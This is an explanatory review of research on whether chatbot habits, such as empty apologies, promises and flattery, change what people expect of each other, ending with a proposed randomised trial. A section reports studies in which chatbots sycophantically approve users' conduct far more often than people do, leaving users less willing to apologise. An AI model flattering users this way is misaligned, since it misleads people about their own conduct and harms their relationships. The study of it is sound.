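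Only one of these experiments is known to have measured what people expected of someone else. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) describes a study in which 184 people played a video game and then exchanged money with a stranger. Those who thought a computer had helped them in the game had lower expectations that help would be returned, and gave the stranger less. This supports Roy's claim about the direction of change, but the study concerned a favour in a game, and people had known about the computer for only a few minutes.

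### How a habit might spread

Guingrich and Graziano think habits carry over because people use the same mental model, or "schema", for a human mind and for an AI that seems to have one, so behaviour they practise with a humanlike chatbot becomes more likely with humans. They contrast this "practice" effect with "relief", in which someone who shouts at a chatbot has less anger left for their family. They find little evidence for relief, and research suggests that venting anger can make people more aggressive.

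One study followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. One mother said her son shouted when she didn't listen, and explained, "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." The boy had apparently formed an expectation of a machine and applied it to his mother. But children also shouted at their parents before voice assistants existed, and the study had no comparison group.

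The experiments on adults don't fit the theory well. It predicts the most carry-over when people see a machine as humanlike, but Harrell and Traeger found that people cooperated less after a game with a partner they saw as a bot and felt less empathy for. Both processes could exist, since a user who treats a chatbot as a person may practise habits with it, while one who treats it as a tool may stay in an impersonal frame of mind for a while afterwards. Only the first process is much like the habit in Roy's argument.

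Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave*, are more sceptical. They see little evidence that people who insult AI assistants go on to treat other people the same way. Some of the insults may be jokes, and nobody outside the companies knows how common they are. Lima and Morisseau cite a study in which people who were abusive towards robots also tended to be more abusive on Twitter generally, which the researchers attributed to personality. They compare the worry with earlier fears about violent video games, which researchers have largely reassessed.

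If expectations formed with chatbots carry over, people could come to expect more of each other. A chatbot replies at once, is never offended and apologises at the first complaint. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) warns that users may come to expect the same lack of friction and boundaries from people. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) likewise mentions that unrealistic expectations could spill over into human relationships. Neither paper tests whether this happens.

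A woman with such expectations would be annoyed when her husband took an hour to say sorry. On Roy's account, she would instead care less about whether he meant it. She could also come to want apologies faster and expect less to follow from them. The harsh ratings in Tey and colleagues' study could reflect higher standards, but they can't show which change would occur with promises or apologies.

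### Weeks of use

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the closest thing to a long-term test. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Chatting had no significant overall effect on people's social health, which the researchers measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

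Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. The theory predicts this, but the support is weak because the measure combined helpful and harmful effects, and the researchers didn't assign people to see Replika as humanlike. People who believe a chatbot has feelings may also be more likely to believe it has changed their lives.

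The lack of an overall effect isn't strong evidence against carry-over either. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and the differences Tey and colleagues found were just over half that size. Three weeks is also short for a change that is supposed to take years.

Another randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), measured loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These outcomes don't show whether chatbot use changes what people expect of each other, since a lonely person can still expect friends to keep their promises.

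A field experiment on the discussion site Reddit also had mostly null results. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) had an apparently human account and an obvious bot account give users awards for their posts. Neither account's awards made recipients more active, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether machines influence people less than humans do. Recipients were more likely to send a thank-you message to the apparently human account.

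No long-term study seems to have compared how heavy and light chatbot users react when another person breaks a promise, apologizes without giving anything up, or makes a claim without taking responsibility for it.

### What people ask of themselves

Chatbots can more directly affect whether people apologise by telling them they have nothing to apologise for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

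In three experiments, 2,405 people either read a response to an imagined conflict or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some responses took their side and others didn't. People who received the flattering responses felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Their willingness was about 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the one with real conflicts. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also report that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

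The researchers compared flattering with unflattering responses and did not include a group that received no advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from people who were more willing to apologise because a chatbot had told them they were wrong. The researchers also measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they did it.

These results don't show that people lose respect for apologies because machines make empty ones. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the response came from a person and others that it came from an AI, which made no significant difference. A flattering friend would presumably have a similar effect. However, most friends are less available than a chatbot and, judging by the forum, less flattering.

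Warning people about flattery may do little to reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner labeling it an AI, others saw a warning about flattery, and a third group also read about the harm flattery can do. The labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they meant to make up with the other person.

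People may also become less honest when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to do tasks in which they could gain by cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. For example, a man selling a car that has been in an accident might be ashamed to write that it hasn't. He may find it easier to ask a chatbot for the most attractive advertisement it can write, and not read the result closely.

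The seller's behaviour fits Roy's worry about words that nobody takes responsibility for better than the flattery experiments do, because the seller benefits from a false statement that he never quite made. But he could behave this way without having learned the habit from chatbots. People have long asked employees to "do whatever it takes" for much the same reason. The buyers who read the advertisement may also be as ready as ever to hold him responsible.

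### Credit and blame for AI-written text

In 2023, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested how far people hold someone responsible for text that a machine wrote. Their experiment, reported in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, had 1,802 participants: 448 in the United Kingdom, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. Robin had written the post alone, with an ordinary language model, or with one trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

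The table compares the ordinary language model with no AI:

| Country | Change in credit for a useful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

(A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.)

Participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit when Robin used AI, but not significantly less blame. British participants blamed Robin more, perhaps because publishing a machine's text after a quick skim seems especially careless. Training the model on Robin's own writing restored much of the credit in Britain and the United States but made little difference to blame.

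Participants expected a person who published machine-written text to take responsibility for it, which counts against the idea that people already accept that nobody is responsible for such text. But in 2023 most people had used chatbots for less than a year, if at all, so the result may describe expectations that have since changed. Repeating the experiment now would be a cheap way to find out, though a difference between the two results could have other causes.

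### A trial of the claim

A better test would randomly assign people to different chatbots for several months and measure how they judge other people's promises and apologies before and after. The most useful comparison is between two chatbots that are equally accurate and differ only in how they deal with mistakes and requests:

| Group | What people use | Example after a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
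| Ordinary | A chatbot that apologises and makes promises | "I'm so sorry. I'll be more careful next time." |
| Plain | The same chatbot without apologies or promises | "That instruction was wrong." |
| No chatbot | A search engine without AI answers | – |

If the ordinary group changed more than the plain group, the empty words would be the likely cause. If both groups changed equally but the group without a chatbot didn't change, the cause would be something else about chatbots, such as their speed or how readily they follow instructions. Nobody would have to make a chatbot worse for the trial, because the ordinary group would get what most users already have.

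The researchers could measure how much a promise raises each participant's confidence that someone will deliver. Suppose a participant works with several real people on small tasks. Some say "I promise I'll send it by Friday", while others only confirm that they have received the task. Before Friday, she estimates how likely each person is to deliver. If she says 80% for those who promised and 60% for the others, a promise adds 20 percentage points. This difference would stay the same if she lowered her estimates for everyone by the same amount.

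Imagine that the average worth of a promise falls from 20 points to 14 in the ordinary group and from 20 to 18 in the plain group. The effect of the chatbot's empty words would be the difference between the two changes:

$$(14 - 20) - (18 - 20) = -4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Researchers should test apologies in a similar way. Some of the partners would deliver late and apologise, and only some of those would then make up for the delay. Participants would say what they expected after the apology, and the researchers would record whether they complained if nothing followed. The two measures together would distinguish participants who expect nothing from those who still expect something but have stopped complaining. The researchers should also ask about chatbots' apologies, in case participants have learned to discount only those.

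The trial would have to be large, because the effect may be small. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 270 people per group if the groups differed by 0.24 standard deviations (d = 0.24), as in Tey and colleagues' first study, and about 1,570 per group if d were 0.1. Measuring everyone beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, and dropouts would increase it.

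A trial on this scale looks feasible but expensive. Harrell and Traeger had 4,171 people across two experiments, but each person played only 20 rounds of a game. Guingrich and Graziano had people do a daily task for 21 days, but they had only 183 participants and the base pay for completing the study was $110. At that rate, three groups of 1,570 people would cost about $518,000 for the first three weeks.

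Even a well-run trial would have limits. Participants would meet other chatbots at work or on company websites, which would make the groups more alike. Adults have had decades to learn what a promise means, so a null result might not hold for a child who learns to talk partly with a chatbot. And if people rely less on promises because a whole office starts sending machine-written ones, a trial that assigned chatbots to scattered individuals would miss most of the change. To detect it, researchers would have to assign whole workplaces to one chatbot or the other and ask the people there how much they still rely on each other's word.
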